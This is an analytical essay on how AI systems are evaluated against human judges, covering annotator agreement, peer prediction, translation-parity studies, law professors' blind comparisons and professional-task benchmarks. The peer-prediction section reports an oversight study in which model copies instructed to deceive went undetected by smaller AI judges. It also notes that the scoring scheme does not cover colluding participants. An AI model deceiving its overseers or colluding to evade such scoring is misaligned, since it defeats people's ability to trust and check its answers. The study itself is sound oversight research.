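Suppose that every annotator labels 70% of items correctly, and that on the other 30%, six annotators in ten give the same wrong answer and four give the right one. The average annotator is then right on 82% of items. Two annotators agree on all the easy items and on 52% of the hard ones, or 85.6% overall, so with a large panel the ceiling on the average annotator's accuracy is about 0.925. A model that always gives the majority's answer matches the combined label every time, so the floor on its accuracy is 1.00. The method therefore rates the model above the average annotator, although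 the model is right on only 70% of items, 12 points fewer. Adding more annotators would not correct this false superiority.

Mistakes that the annotators share only with one another do less harm, because they raise the ceiling and make it harder for a model to pass. Mistakes that the model has also learned are more dangerous, and the language models in the table had learned from labels by the same kinds of annotators who later served as the reference. The networks in the picture experiments had not learned from the workers, so those experiments provide little evidence about whether the assumption holds for text. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a few true labels to check it. That is good advice when a better source of truth exists, but it is doubtful that one exists for the sentiment of a sentence or the neutrality of a news source.

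### Agreement with an average and agreement between people

Agreement figures can also mislead when the model and the people are compared against different standards. *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well models judge figures in published computer-science papers. At least three of sixteen trained annotators rated each of 1,200 figures from 1 to 10 on qualities such as clarity, consistency with the caption and the risk of misleading a reader. The model was within one point of the raters' average in 93.4% of cases, while pairs of raters were within one point of each other in 71.5%.

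The two percentages don't show that the model judges figures better than people do because, as Deng and colleagues say, they measure different things. The model's percentage measures how close it comes to an average, in which the raters' individual quirks partly cancel out, while the people's percentage measures how far two individuals differ, with both sets of quirks included.

Suppose, for a rough estimate, that raters' errors are independent and normally distributed. If two raters are within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, their errors have a standard deviation of about 0.66 points. A fourth rater, as accurate as the other three, would then be within one point of the three raters' average about 81% of the time. One of the three would be within one point of it about 94% of the time, because that rater's own score is part of the average.

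The fair comparison for the model is the fourth rater's 81%. The model still beats that, so it may predict the consensus more closely than one person does. But the scores cluster around 8 because most published figures are good. A model that gave nearly every figure an 8 could come close to most of the averages even if it couldn't tell a good figure from a bad one.

### Experts who can only rule options out

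Votes and averages require annotators who can attempt the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that span several specialties, where an expert may be able to rule out a wrong answer but not choose the right one. For example, a cardiologist may know that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

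Their method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options and one specialist for each option. The researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. A yes provides an ordinary label, and a no rules one option out. Every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out because the choice is random.

Let A be the model's true accuracy and q the share of these ruled-out options that the model avoids choosing. A right answer always avoids the ruled-out option. A wrong answer hits it with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

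q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1), which gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If a model avoids the ruled-out option on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. This estimate doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. Ruling out one option gives less information than naming the right one, so the researcher needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels for the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. For this model, the researcher would need about 386 exclusions to match 100 ordinary labels.

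A perfect model can score 100%, even if no specialist could have answered all the questions. But the specialists have to be right about the options they rule out. If one in a hundred of their exclusions on four-option questions rules out the correct answer, a perfect model's estimated accuracy falls by three points. With ten options, it falls by nine. A model that shares the specialist's mistake also avoids the correct answer, so it is not penalized.

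Yin and colleagues report that the method estimated language models' accuracy well on popular benchmarks, including finance and medical questions, without using the answer key. They also used the estimate to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction does not require anyone to recognise a wrong answer. Economists developed it to reward honest reporting when nobody can check the reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

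In slides for the same work, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because going around the curve adds a rotation to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. According to the slides, the puzzle appeared in the SAT, a US college admission test, in 1982, and its setter got it wrong. If each person in a room gives an answer and guesses what most others will say, someone who has worked out that the answer is 4 can often guess that others will say 3, whereas those who say 3 are unlikely to expect a 4. A person who can predict the others' answers, but whose own answer the others can't predict, probably knows more than they do.

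People could cheat by predicting honestly and answering the puzzle at random. The version for language models therefore asks participants only for answers. Another model, which may be much weaker, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after it sees another's. The participant whose answer it saw earns

log P(other's answer, given this answer) − log P(other's answer).

If the estimate starts at 0.2, an answer that raises it to 0.5 earns 0.92 points, and one that lowers it to 0.1 loses 0.69. A participant's final score is the average of these points over all pairings.

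Under this scheme, if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the answers are distributed, no participant gains by lying while the others are honest. Participants are also rewarded at least as well when everyone is honest as under any other stable pattern of behaviour. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that shared beliefs are unrealistic, and prove that these results hold approximately without them if the group of participants and predictors is large and diverse. Neither proof covers participants who collude.

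They tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, using the answer keys only to check the results. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the predictor, larger models scored higher among three from the same family with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In another test, they told some copies of a model to deceive and others to answer honestly. AI judges that graded the answers directly did worse than random guessing at identifying the deceptive copies when the copies were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor, and it worked better as the size gap widened. In a training experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model that had lost accuracy through training on deceptive answers recovered most of it using scores from a predictor with only 0.135 billion parameters.

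These are impressive results for detecting lies, but they don't show that the method would recognise a model that knows more than everybody else. If nearly everyone answers 3, an answer of 3 helps a simple predictor guess the next answer, but a lone 4 may not. According to the slides, participants also have no incentive to reveal information they know nobody else has, because it doesn't help predict anyone else's answers. A model that had surpassed every expert and every other model would often be in this position. Making the group larger and more diverse reduces the chance that a participant can be sure nobody else has the information, but the slides describe this as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

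### Answers that stand until someone shows an error

An expert who could not have solved a problem may still recognise a mistake in an answer once someone points it out. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) base a test on this in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, counting an answer as correct if no rival model can demonstrate an error in it within a fixed checking budget.

One model writes a question with its own answer, and a rival may challenge either. If a challenge succeeds, the question is dropped. Otherwise, the rival answers the question, and the first model must accept this answer or identify a specific error. The two models can debate the alleged error before the remaining models vote on it. If the vote isn't unanimous, a person judges only the alleged error. In one case, a model had said that the trace norm is based on the sum of an operator's squared eigenvalues, but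 that sum belongs to the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. A mathematician can check that from a sentence or two without grading the whole answer.

The method assumes that wrong answers contain errors that someone can verify from a short excerpt, and that the people and models who check challenges never uphold a false one. Under these assumptions, an upheld challenge proves that an answer is wrong. Stronger critics might still find a mistake in an answer that earlier critics left unchallenged.

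Marro and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on questions from 44 fields of mathematics. They used the results to estimate each model's strength s and each question's difficulty d, assuming that the model answers the question successfully with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s−d)), and ranked the models by strength. The ranking correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with the models' scores in three mathematics competitions. This correlation is encouraging, but eight models of such different ages are easy to rank, and the four strongest clustered at the top.

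The protocol paired a question with a rival model 2,464 times, and 1,897 of these pairings passed the check on the questions. The rivals answered in 1,819 of them. The model that wrote the question accepted 1,201 answers and challenged 618. So about two-thirds of the answers counted as correct because a single model did not challenge them, and a mistake shared by that model and the rival would have gone unnoticed.

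In the main experiment, people with master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science had to decide only 61 claims. Marro and colleagues found that the rankings barely changed when they replaced these people with weak models such as GPT-3.5. They take this as a sign that people could adjudicate between models much stronger than themselves. But changing the verdicts on so few claims could hardly have reordered the models, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the case of the misnamed norm, GPT-3.5 voted for the defender while explaining that the challenge was valid.

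## How better judges overturned a claim of human parity in translation

A sentence can have many good translations, so researchers usually ask people to judge translation quality. In 2018 a team at Microsoft used such judgements to claim that its system translated as well as professionals. Within months, other researchers used more skilled judges, showed them more of the text, and reached a different conclusion.

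### The claim of 2018

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) used news articles from WMT, a yearly conference where competing systems translate the same unseen texts. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave the machine's translations and the scores they gave human ones. They stressed that parity did not mean the machine was better than a translator or free of errors.

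The raters were bilingual crowd workers. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the rest of the article, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The test included deliberately damaged translations to catch inattentive raters. The best version of the system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation averaged 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings each.

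The team ran the evaluation three times on one sample of sentences and once on each of three others, and the system tied with the professional translation every time. Every run used crowd workers and isolated sentences, so repeating the evaluation could reduce chance errors but not errors caused by the type of rater or the missing context.

The definition also makes parity easier to reach with worse raters. Suppose careful judges prefer the human translation in 58% of the pairs where they have a preference. That difference becomes statistically significant after about 150 pairs. If the raters guess on half the pairs, the share falls to 54%, and reaching significance takes about 600 pairs. A study with 300 pairs would then probably find parity only because its raters were guessing.

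### Whole articles, professional raters and the original language

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) compared Microsoft's best output with the same professional translation, using only articles originally written in Chinese. Four professional translators judged which version better expressed the Chinese (adequacy). Another four, who didn't see the Chinese, judged which was better English (fluency). Both groups compared single sentences and whole articles, and could declare ties, which the table leaves out.

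| Question | Text shown | Human preferred | Machine preferred | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | single sentences | 86 | 103 | 0.244 |
| Adequacy | whole articles | 104 | 74 | below 0.05 |
| Fluency | single sentences | 106 | 66 | below 0.01 |
| Fluency | whole articles | 99 | 44 | below 0.001 |

On adequacy, the machine's win rate, excluding ties, fell from 54% when raters judged sentences to 42% when they judged articles. The raters' professional skill alone had not been enough to show a difference between the two translations. In one six-sentence article, the human translator consistently called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of those sentences can't tell that the name changes.

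The study was small, and its raters often disagreed (κ between 0.13 and 0.32). If the judgements were independent, chance would rarely produce the shift on adequacy but could easily produce the smaller shift on fluency, where the human translation's share rose from 62% to 69%.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) also found a problem with the test texts. Only about half of Microsoft's 2,001 sentences came from Chinese news. The rest came from English news that human translators had put into Chinese for WMT, so the machine was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the translated sentences in this test had a less varied vocabulary.

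Toral and colleagues asked two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers to rank the human translation and the machine translations from Microsoft and Google. The raters went through each article in order and could see the neighbouring sentences. A method called TrueSkill turned their 6,675 pairwise judgements into scores, where higher is better.

| Judgements counted | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference |
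| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All raters, text originally English | 0.772 | 1.059 | no |
| All raters, text originally Chinese | 1.939 | 1.199 | yes |
| Professionals, text originally Chinese | 2.247 | 1.197 | yes |
| Non-professionals, text originally Chinese | 1.324 | 0.940 | no |

The professionals saw a wider gap than the non-professionals and agreed with each other more (κ = 0.254 against 0.130), though two professionals are weak evidence about professionals in general. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found that, on text originally written in Chinese, even the crowd workers had scored the human translation significantly higher. So the parity result was partly due to the choice of texts, not only to the raters.

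The human translations had faults too. One English headline described a loft in downtown Los Angeles getting a cosy makeover. It had been translated into Chinese, and the human translation back into English read "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Microsoft's system produced "open-plan factory loft has undergone a comfortable makeover". Both professionals preferred the machine's version. Toral and colleagues suspected that an inexperienced translator had done some of this work or had poorly corrected a machine's output. Even a sound finding of parity with such translations would have been little evidence of parity with the best translators.

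### Professionals who marked every error

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger test on translations from WMT 2020, by which time the systems had improved. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked the errors in ten anonymised versions of the same documents, with three of them marking each segment, usually a sentence. The penalty was one point for a minor error, five for a major one, 25 for an unreadable segment, and a tenth of a point for a small punctuation error.

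The researchers also collected ordinary ratings from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and a separate group of professionals. Both groups used the same scale and could see the surrounding document, so comparing their ratings shows the effect of skill, although the professionals also gave three ratings per segment while the crowd workers gave one. The table shows how selected translations ranked under each method. WMT's own ratings came from crowd workers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German.

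| Translation | WMT's ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals marking errors | Error points per segment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English to German: Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| English to German: Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| English to German: Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| English to German: Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| English to German: OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
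| Chinese to English: Human A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Chinese to English: Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
| Chinese to English: VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.03 |

In the Chinese pair, Human B rose from last of the nine translations WMT had ranked to second of ten, and VolcTrans dropped from first to third. Professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation on both scales, so the humans' lead didn't depend on marking errors, though marking them made the gap clearer.

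Human P helps explain the crowd's mistakes. Linguists wrote it by rewording an existing translation as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. WMT's raters ranked it last, while the professionals recognised it as correct. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), crowd workers judging German-to-English translations from 2022 also favoured literal machine output and gave lower ranks to human translations that departed from the reference.

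### Raising the judges' skill as a test

These studies suggest a test for any claim that depends on people's judgement, including claims based on blind preferences in law and other professions. Researchers can repeat the comparison with more skilled judges who see more of the relevant material. If the verdict reverses, the original one reflected the first judges' limits rather than the quality of the work.

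This inference requires some reason to trust the second group beyond its qualifications, because professional translators might simply like the way their colleagues write. Läubli and colleagues also started from the assumption that human translation was still better, and looked for a method sensitive enough to show it. The best evidence that the professionals weren't just being loyal is that Läubli and colleagues checked articles where they had strongly preferred the human version and found flaws in the machine's version that anyone can confirm, such as the app with three names. The professionals in Toral and colleagues' study also preferred the machine's translation when the human translator had done badly, as with the loft.

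Agreement among the judges is a weaker reason to trust their ratings. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, pre-selected crowd workers' ratings of translations into Egyptian Arabic had a correlation of 0.96, while professional translators' and linguists' ratings of translations into Japanese had a correlation of only 0.28. This difference does not show that the crowd workers were better judges.

Other changes between the two comparisons also matter. If Toral and colleagues had brought in professional translators and removed the back-translated sentences at the same time, they could not have told which change overturned the parity result.

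If better judges do not reverse the verdict, the machine may be as good as the first judges thought, or the better judges may be missing the same flaws. Each more skilled panel that fails to overturn the verdict makes the second explanation less likely, especially if its members have different training. But no panel can be more skilled than the top experts, so the test is better at exposing a false claim of superiority than at confirming a true one. It could still reveal hidden superiority if the machine's lead grew as the judges improved.

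### Where human translations rank now

The findings of 2018 to 2021 no longer describe the best systems. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could give one app three names. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, gave language models whole documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 95% of them in one piece and ranked first among the machines in 14 language pairs. The ratings could not reliably separate the translations in each pair's winning group, and that group included the human reference in only six of 15 pairs.

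WMT now uses a method related to error marking for most languages. Raters mark each error as minor or major, then score the passage from 0 to 100. But the raters' backgrounds differ widely, and the human translations did best where professionals were judging.

| Who judged | Human reference in the winning group | Human reference below it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional translators or linguists | English to Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese | English to Chinese |
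| Linguists, annotators, researchers and students at Charles University | none | English to Czech; Czech to German and Ukrainian |
| Crowd workers chosen for past performance | English to Egyptian Arabic | English to Ukrainian, Russian, Serbian, Maasai and Bhojpuri |

The human reference translations were in the winning group in five of the six language pairs that professionals judged, but in only one of the other nine. This resembles the 2018 result, but professionals and crowd workers judged different languages, and the references came from different agencies. Machines also have less text to learn from in Icelandic and Estonian than in Russian. WMT would have to have professionals judge the same Russian and Serbian translations as the crowd workers to find out whether the raters caused the difference.

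AI judges could not have settled the question of human parity. Kocmi and colleagues had two of them score the human reference translations, and the Russian and Icelandic references scored lowest. Human raters also ranked the Russian reference low, in the third group. But experienced Icelandic translators ranked the Icelandic reference alone in first place, 20 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Stricter judging hasn't always restored the human lead either. *REBEAL* (2026) examined WMT's error-marking campaigns, which use the method that put every human translation first in Freitag and colleagues' study. In 2022 and 2023, the human reference still ranked first in five of six language pairs. In the three pairs from 2024, one of which had two references, the references ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth. Untrained raters' preference for literal wording cannot explain the 2024 rankings or the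 English-to-Chinese result of 2025, because the raters in both were professionals.

The results are good evidence that machines now outperform some of the human translations that WMT uses, but much weaker evidence that they outperform top translators. In the campaigns that *REBEAL* examined, between 18.6% and 86.7% of reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. The 2025 references came from professional agencies, but Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that quality is hard to secure even from professionals, particularly because they had deliberately chosen difficult texts that year.

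Some of the marked errors may also be deliberate choices. *REBEAL* found added content in every set of references. Freitag and colleagues had found that additions were one of the few categories in which humans did worse than machines in the WMT 2020 translations, and they suggested that translators add words to make a text read better. Whether an addition is a fault or good writing is partly for translators to decide, and a fixed penalty can lower the score of a freer and better translation.

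This matters most for literature, which received the highest scores of any text type in 2025. For English to Chinese, the top entry averaged 98.3 on literature and 87.7 on news. But the English literary text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and WMT had not selected it for difficulty, as it had the news texts. Kocmi and colleagues also warn that error marking can give a high score to a translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice or is less enjoyable to read. The scores are therefore poor evidence that machines match a leading literary translator. A better test would be to have experienced literary translators and readers compare whole works.

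For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare the outputs of all submitted systems. In that evaluation, according to *In the Blind* (2026), raters marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems but did not record the type of each error. But the references have changed. According to WMT's (2026) instructions for its companion task on automatic scoring, any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed. Neither kind is a translator's independent work, so a system that beats them has not necessarily beaten a human translator.

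## Blind comparisons by law professors and other professionals

Two answers to a legal question may both be defensible, so a lawyer comparing them often has no reference to check them against. Researchers therefore use blind pairwise comparisons. In one from 2025, contract-law professors chose a model's answer over a colleague's about three times out of four.

### Short answers to students' questions

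For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools who had all taught contract law from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions that first-year students typically ask after class, and the researchers chose 40 of them, ten from each of four types. Two types require recall, one of a case or statute and the other of a legal doctrine. Hypotheticals apply the law to invented facts. In one, someone offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race and tries to revoke the offer when the swimmers are halfway. Policy questions ask why a rule exists.

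Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had submitted, spending no more than three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM runs largely on Gemini 2.5 Pro but could also consult the casebook. Both models were told to answer like a professor in office hours, ideally in about 90 words, the average length of the answers that the professors had supplied with their questions.

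The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. Some pairs compared a professor's answer with a model's, and others compared answers from the two models. For each pair, the professors had to pick the answer they would rather give to a student, with no ties allowed. They could flag either answer as harmful to learning.

| | Models | Professors |
| --- | --- | --- |
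| Average win rate, model against professor | 75.33% | 24.67% |
| Individual win rates | Gemini 75.92%, NotebookLM 74.75% | 2.96% to 51.15% |
| Average share of judges flagging an answer as harmful | 3.53% | 12.06% |
| Individual harm rates | Gemini 3.41%, NotebookLM 3.64% | 1.00% to 39.75% |

Every judge preferred the models overall, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56% of pairs. The type of question made little difference, with Gemini's win rate ranging from 74.24% for hypotheticals to 77.17% for cases and statutes. The professors knew the cases well and could check those answers from memory, so the win rate on cases and statutes is some evidence that they weren't only rewarding fluent argument.

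The harm flags add to the win rates, because an answer can win a comparison and still be bad. But the flag rates varied widely among professors, which the averages don't show. One professor's answers drew fewer flags than either model's, while about four in ten judges flagged another's. The flags also come from the same sixteen people, who would not have flagged a mistake they all share.

### What a win rate of 75% can mean

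The Bradley–Terry model converts pairwise results into ratings. It gives each competitor i a strength ξᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^−(ξᵢ − ξⱼ)).

A 75% win rate means odds of 3 to 1. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 400-point gap multiplies the odds by ten, so odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points. By the same conversion, the best professor was 8 points above the models and the weakest about 606 points below them. When Salinas and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons, Gemini ranked first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

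These ratings are based on judges' votes, unlike chess ratings, which are based on game results. The judges' ratings show how consistently they preferred an answer, not how much better it was. An answer that is only slightly better will win every comparison if all the judges notice the difference. If none of them can see the difference, even a far better answer will win only about half.

To allow for judges' mistakes, suppose that the model's answer is truly better in a share p of pairs, and that a judge picks the better answer with probability q, whoever wrote it. The agreement-score formula then gives the model's win rate, with the judge in place of the reference standard:

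w = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the judges' mistakes are independent, two of them agree on a pair with probability q² + (1 − q)². Several combinations give a win rate of 75%:

| Model truly better in | Judges right in | Win rate | Two judges agree in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% of pairs | 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% of pairs | 81% | 75% | 70% |
| 75% of pairs | 100% | 75% | 100% |

To distinguish between these cases, we need to know how often the judges agreed as well as the win rate. When several professors judged the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a professor, any two of them agreed about 65% of the time on hypotheticals and on doctrine, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. For hypotheticals, 65% agreement implies that a judge was right about 77% of the time, and Gemini's win rate then implies that its answer was better in about 94% of pairs. For policy, the same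 calculation implies that a judge was right 87% of the time and that Gemini's answer was better in roughly 85% of pairs. On these assumptions, the judges' mistakes made the model's lead look smaller than it was.

Salinas and colleagues use the agreement figures differently, as evidence that the professors share a professional standard. For each pair of answers, they calculate a minimum level of agreement, |1 − 2m|, where m is the share of judges who chose the model. Actual agreement is usually well above this minimum, but it can never be below it, because both numbers come from the same votes. If three of five judges choose the model, four of the ten possible pairs of judges agree, which is 40% against a minimum of 20%. A three-to-two split would give the same figures even if the judges had chosen by tossing coins.

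A better baseline is the rate of agreement expected from judges who each choose Gemini 76% of the time but otherwise choose independently. Two such judges would agree about 63% of the time. The professors' agreement was clearly higher than that only on policy questions, so the evidence that they share a standard is weaker than the paper suggests.

### How a taste for style could produce the same figure

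These calculations assume that judges are no more likely to err in the model's favour than in the professor's. A preference for a certain style would break that assumption. Suppose the professor and the model write the better answer equally often. The judge picks the better answer in half the pairs and the more polished one, which is always the model's, in the other half. The model then wins 75% of the comparisons (½ + ½ × ½), even though its answers are no better than the professor's overall.

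More generally, if judges go by polish in a share s of pairs, the win rate is s + (1 − s)p. A model whose answers are better in only 40% of pairs (p = 0.4) would still win 75% of them if s were about 0.58, and so would falsely appear superior. Agreement among the judges would not reveal the problem. In the example with equally good answers, two judges would agree 75% of the time, close to the professors' agreement rate on policy.

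Length, legible handwriting and legal jargon seem to influence legal graders. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal writing, cites research in which grades rose with each of them.

Salinas and colleagues tested for a style effect by measuring seven features of each answer: length, structure, readability, confidence of tone, references to legal authority, signs of nuanced reasoning, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. They then estimated how well differences in these features predicted the professors' choices. Only length clearly helped. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of winning. Answers that were easier to read or used more teaching devices did worse.

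The models won more often than these features predicted. The gap was widest in the pairs where the features most favoured the professor's answer, so length and tone don't fully explain the models' lead.

The test does not show how much of the rest was due to legal content. All seven features came from counting words and sentence patterns, which can miss a well-chosen opening or a smooth transition. A more direct test would have a model polish the professors' answers without changing their legal content, and then repeat the comparison.

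Another result casts doubt on whether the professors mainly rewarded accuracy. NotebookLM had the casebook and Gemini did not, yet on questions that the casebook answers, NotebookLM won only 42% of its comparisons with Gemini, hardly more than its 40% overall. Salinas and colleagues suggest that Gemini could already answer questions about basic doctrine without the book, or that the length of the chapters made NotebookLM's answers worse. Both explanations are plausible, but judges who spent less than a minute on each pair may also have failed to notice which answer was more faithful to the book.

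The professors' preferences also don't show what students would learn. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge this, and it matters in practice because the professors favoured harder prose. *StudentBench* (2026) measured learning directly among people preparing for the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. It also found that the more experts preferred an AI tutor's quantitative practice problems, the less often students tended to dispute the answers (a rank correlation of 0.71). Expert preference therefore seems to be a partial guide to students' experience, although a disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong.

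### Whether the models beat the best professors

The study is good evidence that, for quick answers of this kind, professors prefer the models to the average colleague in the group. The best colleague tied with the two models, winning 51.15% of comparisons against them. The margin of error on that figure is about seven points either way, because the 2,918 comparisons average at most 182 per professor. The top scorer among sixteen professors was probably also somewhat lucky, and might do slightly worse on new questions.

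The conditions of the test matter more than this margin. An expert's advantage often comes from looking things up, noticing an exception and redrafting, but the professors had three minutes and were told not to do research. The models didn't need more time to do their best on answers of this length. These conditions are reasonably close to office hours, but the results are little guide to how a model would compare with a leading scholar who had worked on a legal opinion for a week. Unfamiliar topics don't explain the professors' losses, because the results hardly changed after excluding the 14 of their 153 answers that they had marked as outside their course or as needing research.

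The judges also worked quickly, averaging about 45 seconds per comparison in trial runs once they had some practice. In the translation studies, showing raters more of the relevant material could reverse a verdict, and more time might have the same effect in law. A professor who checked each answer against the cases might find errors in the models' or the colleagues' answers that a quick reading missed.

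Sixteen of the 60 people invited agreed to participate. They were more likely than the invited group as a whole to teach at one of the fourteen top-ranked law schools (38% versus 22%) and to have tenure (94% versus 83%). They appear to be among the paper's authors, who include the three professors who wrote the casebook, and few people are likely to know that book better. But the participants were not chosen for their skill at writing short explanations, so the best person at this task may not have been in the group.

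Salinas and colleagues also checked whether the professors who wrote the best answers preferred their colleagues' answers over the models' more often than other judges did. They should have if the models' answers had flaws that only a strong lawyer could see. The study found no significant trend. This is a small version of the test from translation in which more skilled judges repeat the comparison, and the models passed it. However, with only sixteen judges, the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

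People judged only the two models from 2025. To rank newer ones, Salinas and colleagues had an AI judge, Llama 4 Maverick, make 42,652 further comparisons. Every model ranked above the professors' average, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first. The researchers conclude that the gap between models and professors has kept widening.

The researchers had first checked the AI judge against the professors' majority vote, which it matched about as often as the most typical professor did. This agreement makes it a good predictor of these professors' preferences, but does not show that either the AI judge or the professors could recognise an answer better than any professor could write. AI judges also have their own biases, such as favouring longer answers.

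### Work that takes professionals hours

Short answers are a small part of professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests longer tasks, which take an expert seven hours on average. They come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results cover 220 of them, five for each occupation.

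The graders worked in the same occupation and saw the products without labels. They took more than an hour over each comparison, far longer than the law professors. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human product. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models; graders rated 47.6% of its products as good as or better than the human one. Several generations of models have appeared since, so these results are a poor guide to current systems.

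The 47.6% counts ties as well as wins, so parity is above 50% whenever graders declare any ties. For example, if graders compared two equally good professionals and called 20% of the pairs ties, each professional would win or tie 60% of the time.

Each task also has only one human product for comparison, made by the experienced professional who set the task. That person had the advantage of knowing exactly what was wanted, but nobody checked whether the best person in the occupation would have done better.

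In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) compared AI work with two sets of human work on the same 220 tasks, one by experts working alone and one by experts who used AI. The model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it matched or beat the unassisted ones, although its own work was the same in both comparisons. The meaning of "better than an expert" can therefore differ greatly depending on the tools the expert may use.

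An AI judge made those comparisons. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 products by GLM 5.2, or 72%. With so few cases, the true agreement rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

In the original study, human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automatic grader that OpenAI trained agreed with them 66% of the time. If each comparison had only two possible verdicts and the graders' mistakes were independent, 71% agreement would mean each grader was right about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82% of comparisons. This is a rough limit, because graders probably make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large.

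Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their measure has no upper limit, because researchers can replace the human work with work from ever stronger models. Chess engines can be compared with each other in this way because the rules determine who won. With this measure, the graders would still be professionals, comparing two pieces of work that might both be better than their own.

Presentation influenced these graders as well. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and formatting, GPT-5 for accuracy, and Claude scored higher overall. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files and how the pages would look, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The instruction eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half its PDFs and reduced the share of slide decks with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Graders aren't wrong to reward presentation, since clients care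 about it, but such a gain is weak evidence of professional knowledge.

The comparisons may not have been fully blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. The tasks also left out much of what makes experts valuable, since each request contained all the necessary context and nobody had to question a client or rely on unwritten knowledge of how a company works. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

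### Strict criteria and no human score

A model can win a comparison with a wrong answer if the other answer is worse. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark from Surge AI, avoids this by scoring each answer against fixed criteria. Professionals wrote 70 requests about spreadsheet files, with 791 yes-or-no criteria in total. An AI judge that can open the file checks each criterion, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its request. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median of the 20 systems was 19.3%.

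Passing is hard because a single omission means failure. In one task, the user wanted every code in a clinical data file that marks a patient as housebound. GPT-6 Astra found three of the eight codes and described all three correctly. A grader comparing that answer with another might have been satisfied with it, since only someone who had searched the whole file would know that five codes were missing.

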